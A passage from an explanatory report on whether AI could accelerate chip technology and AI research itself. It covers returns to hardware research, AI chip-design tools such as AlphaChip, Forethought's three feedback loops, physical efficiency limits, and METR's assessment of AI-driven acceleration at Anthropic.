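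*r* may also no longer be 5. Transistor density roughly doubled in the seven years between TSMC's "7 nm" and "2 nm" generations. If research effort kept growing by 6.8% a year, it rose by about 0.7 doublings in that time, which would make *r* only about 1.5. This estimate is crude, because the formula applies to steady growth and the calculation uses density instead of transistors per chip. But it suggests that *r* has moved closer to 1. The size of atoms will eventually end the returns from shrinking transistors.

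Dividing one growth rate by another also attributes all of the progress to research effort. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) warns that this probably overstates returns substantially in computer chess, where the data are unusually good. It estimates returns of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a leading chess program, which is below the threshold. For chips, some of the progress may have come from science and engineering in other industries, which the effort figures leave out. Even so, *r* for chips would drop to 1 only if growing research effort accounted for less than a fifth of the growth in transistors.

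The objections of Guzey and colleagues would instead raise the estimate of *r*. If effort rose less than 18-fold, each doubling of effort achieved more, and *r* is higher than 5.

Even with a high *r*, acceleration could be gradual. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, estimates that the world spends about $100 billion a year on hardware research, give or take a factor of ten. It assumes a *λ* of 0.4 for research labour, based on the chess data, but only 0.14 for research spending, because extra money buys proportionally less extra research. At that value, doubling the spending speeds up progress by only about 10%. If machine research also had a *λ* of 0.14 and *r* were still 5, the fifth doubling in the table would take about 1.4 years.

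### Why design software didn't make growth accelerate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites chip-design software as an example of an older feedback loop. Nobody has a good measure of how much this software sped up design work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a study of hardware design, points out that the tasks changed too much for a simple comparison. Engineers today design far more complicated chips than engineers did in the 1980s, with different teams and different standards for when a design is finished.

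It lists several tools that shortened particular steps instead. From the 1980s, model checking let computers test whether a circuit obeyed rules that engineers had written. In the 2010s, the programming language Chisel let engineers generate many related designs from one description. Later open-source tools made it easier to simulate whole systems and get feedback on the physical layout. None of the evidence shows how much these tools alone sped up a complete project.

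The growth model includes the benefit of such tools without measuring it separately. Researchers in 2014 had far better computers than researchers in 1971, and the estimate of *β* already reflects that advantage but is still above zero, at 0.2. Even with improving tools, a team of constant size would have needed about 15% longer for each doubling than for the one before. Nintil asks why research should get harder faster than the tools improve, and has no good explanation.

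One likely reason is that the tools did only part of the engineers' work, so the remaining work limited how fast they could go, much as factory qualification limits progress with new materials. If software does the work that fills 80 of the 100 days engineers spend on a design, they can finish at most five times as many designs, however fast the computer is.

If the same fivefold saving applied to all chip research, it would still equal 2.3 doublings of effort, which with *r* at 5 would eventually add nearly 12 extra doublings of performance. But the gain would happen only once, so growth would speed up for a while and then return to the pace set by the number of researchers.

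The same distinction appears in growth models. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that standard research-based models generally produce explosive growth when people can increase the supply of labour by reinvesting what they produce. A chip company can spend its profits on more computers, but it can't manufacture experienced engineers. As long as every project needed those engineers, faster computers made each of them more productive but didn't increase their number. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies a similar test to current AI research and estimates that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is getting stronger.

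## AI systems that help design chips

Growth would accelerate if machines could do the chip industry's research and the returns to that research stayed as high as they were from 1971 to 2014. Chip design would be the easiest part of the industry's work for machines to take over, because designers work almost entirely on computers. Companies already use AI for several design tasks, but most of the savings they have reported are for small parts of the job.

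### AlphaChip and the placement of blocks

Engineers have to decide where to put a chip's large blocks, such as memory arrays. A poor arrangement needs longer wires, which waste energy and delay signals. Nobody can try every arrangement, since there are nearly 10¹⁵⁰ ways to put 50 blocks on a grid of 1,000 squares.

AlphaChip, a program that Google researchers introduced in 2020, places a chip's blocks one at a time. Other software then arranges the smaller cells around them and scores the layout on wiring length and on how crowded the cells and wires are. AlphaChip learns by trial and error, so choices that led to good scores become more likely in later attempts. In a 2021 paper in *Nature*, its developers reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers.

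AlphaChip also improves with training. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that a version trained on other blocks took 6 hours to produce a layout that a version without that training needed 48 hours to approach. Google has used AlphaChip to help design several generations of its AI chips, called TPUs. The wire-length savings below come from Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement and compare AlphaChip's layouts with those of Google's own engineers.

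| Chip | Design sent to the factory | AlphaChip layouts used | Average saving in wire length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | 10 | 3.2% |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Trillium | October 2022 | 25 | 6.2% |

A 6% saving is useful, but it is small compared with the 40% by which AI hardware's energy efficiency improves each year.

Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, disputed the *Nature* results in 2023. Goldie and her co-authors replied that the critics had skipped the practice stage, stopped training too early and tested the program on 45 nm and 12 nm circuits, although Google used it for circuits of 7 nm and below. The critics had also run only 26 copies of the program to gather experience, while the original work used 512. *Nature* reviewed the paper again and upheld it in an addendum published in September 2024.

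The critics, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, then repeated their tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), a revised version of their study. They started from a model that Google had already trained, doubled the recommended number of training rounds and added 7 nm circuits. Human experts still did better than AlphaChip with far less computing, and so did simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help.

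This answers several of Google's objections, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Cheng and colleagues used public test circuits instead of Google's own, and they left out a newer version of AlphaChip that works with another placement program. Google's best evidence is a blind comparison from 2020. Goldie and colleagues report that AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with a few ties, but the tools' licences forbid publishing the details. Google's growing use of AlphaChip suggests that it helps Google's engineers, but doesn't show that it beats the best conventional methods.

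### Other design and factory tools

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that do best in automatic tests. It removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, but according to DeepMind's paper, standard design software also found this improvement at a later stage. AlphaEvolve had a clearer effect on software, where it made one important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models 23% faster and so cut total training time by 1%.

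NVIDIA has used AI to design adders, the circuits that add numbers. The best one was 25% smaller than an equally fast adder designed by a commercial tool. NVIDIA's H100 chip contains nearly 13,000 circuits of this kind, but if each had 5,000 transistors, they would make up less than 0.1% of the chip's transistors.

In 2022, Dally gave an example of a larger saving. NVIDIA has to redraw its library of standard cells for every new manufacturing process, which used to take about ten people most of a year. A program could by then draw 92% of the cells in a few days on a couple of GPUs. This nearly eliminates the task, but ten person-years is only about 0.3% of the 3,000 person-years that a new GPU takes.

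Faster computing also helps factories make chips. Light spreads out as it passes through a lithography mask, so engineers calculate a distorted mask pattern that will print the right shapes. NVIDIA said in 2023 that its cuLitho software cut this calculation from two weeks to eight hours for one mask by running it on GPUs, and TSMC began using the software in production in 2024. This is a feedback loop, since GPUs help make the next GPUs. However, most of the gain came from faster arithmetic, not from AI.

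Newer tools attempt longer stretches of the work. In February 2026 Cadence, which sells chip-design software, launched an AI agent that writes circuit descriptions, tests them and fixes the errors it finds. Cadence claims up to ten times the productivity on these tasks. That figure doesn't measure how much sooner a whole chip will be ready, because engineers still have to do the remaining work.

### Three feedback loops

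Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, considers what would happen if AI took over all of this work and more. It separates three feedback loops. AI could improve AI software, improve chip technology, or work with robots to produce more chips.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration | Room for improvement |
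|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 65% | 6 |
| Chip production | Building and running factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5, using energy available on Earth |

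The essay calls these numbers very rough, and they assume that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. It predicts that AI will take over software first, because AI companies can observe their own work and test a program without manufacturing anything. Chip technology would come later, because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another and many experiments have to be physical. The loops would add to each other, and the essay gives software and chip technology together a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration, and all three loops a 90% chance.

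Delays also differ within the chip technology loop. A factory can often start making a new NVIDIA design without changing its equipment. An improvement by ASML takes longer because it has to build new machines and chipmakers have to install them. Basic materials science can take longer still, but Forethought considers it a smaller source of progress than chip design and ASML's research. That agrees with the history of lithography, which may account for most of the share that Magee credited to materials and processes.

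The 65% estimate relies on past returns of about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of hardware research, similar to the figure derived earlier for transistor counts. The essay accepts that this return would be lower if it counted only the thinking and not the equipment, and that it will fall as chips approach physical limits, but still expects it to stay above the threshold of one.

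In the production loop, twice as many robots can build twice as many factories and robots, which gives steady exponential growth. Any improvement in the robots makes growth accelerate. Scarce raw materials could weaken this loop if each tonne took more work to extract, but according to the essay, innovation has more than made up for such scarcity in the past.

### How much room chips have left

The six orders of magnitude for chip technology come from a limit that Rolf Landauer described in 1961. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. This lowers the entropy of the memory by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy as heat. The minimum energy is

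*E* = *kT* ln 2,

which at 27 °C is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimated a much lower ceiling for conventional chips, about 200 times the energy efficiency of the best ones at the time, with a plausible range of 50 to 1,000 times. At that ceiling, a chip would do about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations on 4-bit numbers per joule.

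The next table puts the two estimates on the same scale. The H100 doesn't do 4-bit arithmetic, so the figure in its row is the energy of a 16-bit operation divided by 16, following the rule for multipliers.

| | Energy per 4-bit operation | Multiple of the minimum for erasing one bit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ J | 16 million |
| Epoch AI's ceiling for conventional chips | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ J | 74,000 |
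| Six orders of magnitude better than the H100 | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ J | 16 |

The estimates differ because they assume different kinds of switch. A conventional chip charges a wire to represent a 1 and throws that energy away when the wire returns to 0. The loss each time is

*E* = ½*CV*²,

where *C* is the capacitance and *V* the voltage. A wire 1 micrometre long has a capacitance of about 0.2 femtofarads (millionths of a billionth of a farad). At 0.7 volts it wastes 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 17,000 times Landauer's minimum, and one operation involves many wires. Reducing the voltage to 0.1 volts would cut the loss 49-fold, but ordinary transistors leak too much to work well at such a low voltage.

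Forethought also allows only about two orders of magnitude within the current approach to chip-making, so it largely agrees with Epoch AI. The other four orders of magnitude depend on a technology that doesn't yet exist as a product.

Even a switch with a very low voltage would have trouble reaching the efficiency in the last row of the table, because heat can flip a bit at random. In a simple model, a switching event with energy *E* has an exp(−*E*/*kT*) chance of error. A chip with 100 billion transistors, each switching a billion times a second, has about 3 × 10²⁷ switching events a year. To keep the expected number of errors to one a year, *E* has to be about 63 *kT*, or 91 times Landauer's minimum. Neural networks can tolerate more errors, but even one error in a million switching events requires 20 times the minimum for each event. The last row of the table allows only 16 times the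 minimum for an entire operation.

A millionfold gain in energy efficiency would require circuits that recover most of the energy they use, for example by charging and discharging wires slowly. Reversible computing avoids erasing bits, so it could in principle use less energy than Landauer's minimum for erasing them. Such circuits are slower, so a computer would need more of them to do the same work in the same time, which could raise its price even as its energy use fell.

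If energy efficiency kept improving at the recent pace of 40% a year, chips would reach a limit of 200 times the H100's efficiency about 16 years after the H100, around 2038, and a limit of a million times after about 41 years. With faster research, they would reach either limit sooner. Factories could keep making chips cheaper after the energy per operation stopped falling, although electricity would then make up a growing share of the cost of computing.

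### The limit set by physical experiments

The main objection to the idea that progress in chip technology will feed on itself and accelerate is that reasoning is only part of the research. Engineers also need test wafers, measuring instruments and time on factory equipment, which an AI system can't replace with more reasoning.

As with the qualification of new materials, the slower step limits the gain. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments that have to wait for it. If AI makes the thinking *x* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

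2/(1 + 1/*x*).

This can never exceed 2. But researchers can sometimes use more thinking to make up for fewer experiments, for instance by analysing old results more carefully. Economists often represent this with a Cobb–Douglas formula,

research output = (thinking)^*a* × (experiments)^(1−*a*),

where *a* measures the importance of thinking. The table compares the two models when *a* is one-half and the supply of experiments stays the same.

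| Increase in thinking | Speed-up if every experiment is necessary | Speed-up if thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.998 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Whether progress can accelerate depends on the model. If every experiment is necessary, faster computers bring a single increase in speed, and growth then slows as further improvements get harder. In the Cobb–Douglas model, if the amount of thinking rises in proportion to computing performance, research effort rises as performance to the power *a*. Progress then accelerates if *a* times the returns to research is above 1. This requires *a* to exceed 0.2 if returns are five, or two-thirds if returns are 1.5, the rough estimate for recent transistor density.

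### Replies to the objection

Better thinking can make each experiment more useful, as Di Gianluca and colleagues' filters for predicted compounds did. If a laboratory got three times as much from every experiment, the cap in the first model would rise from 2 to 6. Raising the cap further would require another improvement in how researchers choose experiments each time.

Many experiments in chip design are computations. Designers run simulations to test whether a circuit works, and faster chips run more simulations for the same money. More computing power therefore allows both more thinking and more experiments, so the objection applies much less to design than to manufacturing.

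A growing industry can also buy more equipment and run more experiments in parallel. Forethought adds that AI would speed up the quickest parts of the work first, and that the resulting progress would help shorten the slower parts. For its production loop, Forethought also assumes that robots would eventually build the equipment.

These replies are strongest for chip design, where many of the past decade's gains can't be repeated. They are weaker for new kinds of switch, which would have to supply four of the six orders of magnitude. Inventing one would probably require new materials and years of laboratory and factory experiments. Chip design has the fewest physical bottlenecks of the loops, but it may therefore run out of improvements before it can help produce a new switch.

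### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best current evidence that AI speeds up its own development concerns AI models, not chips. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was speeding up the company's research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

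Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

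Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A single jump in AI progress is hard to distinguish from continuous acceleration, as in the long record of computing speed. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at its old pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation. Including them raises the central estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. This is better evidence of acceleration, but it covers only about a year.

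Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the estimate to calculate how much faster the researchers must be. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI models improve because companies use more training computation and because better methods use it more efficiently. If each supplies half of the growth and only the methods speed up, the methods must improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If methods supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

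Testing new methods requires computation too. Cotra assumes that researchers' work and computing for experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb–Douglas model with *a* set to one-half. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra thinks the current figure may be about ten, because researchers have already made the easy improvements, and Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. On these assumptions, speeding up research work about tenfold only doubles the overall rate of progress, so experiments limit progress even in a field where they all run on computers.

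Anthropic's supply of computing for experiments may not have stayed on its old path, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing as well. The essay uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing for research)^0.45.

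If labour and computing both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI itself explains less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, well below METR's 80%. METR's statement about training computation doesn't settle the disagreement, because companies also use computing for experiments, separately from a model's final training. If Tadepalli is right, the faster progress depended heavily on access to more chips.

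### How long acceleration might take

In a November 2026 discussion, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed mainly about how far AI could improve without more chips. Erdil saw a 10–20% chance that AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude over the next three years using a fixed supply of computing (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). His median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo put the chance of such an acceleration above 50% and thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027.

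Kokotajlo expects AI's current weaknesses, such as needing large amounts of data, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. Erdil thinks the existing evidence is too weak to justify much confidence in that. METR found faster progress and no clear sign of a bottleneck, which partly supports Kokotajlo's side. But this finding doesn't show what would happen with a fixed supply of computing, because Anthropic's supply kept growing.

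Erdil also co-wrote Epoch AI's estimate that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient. If AI needs ever more computing to keep improving, its progress will depend on how quickly companies can approach that limit and build more factories, however fast AI research moves. If AI software can instead improve a great deal while running on existing chips, AI systems could become capable chip researchers long before the chips change much, although they would still have to wait for wafers to be manufactured.
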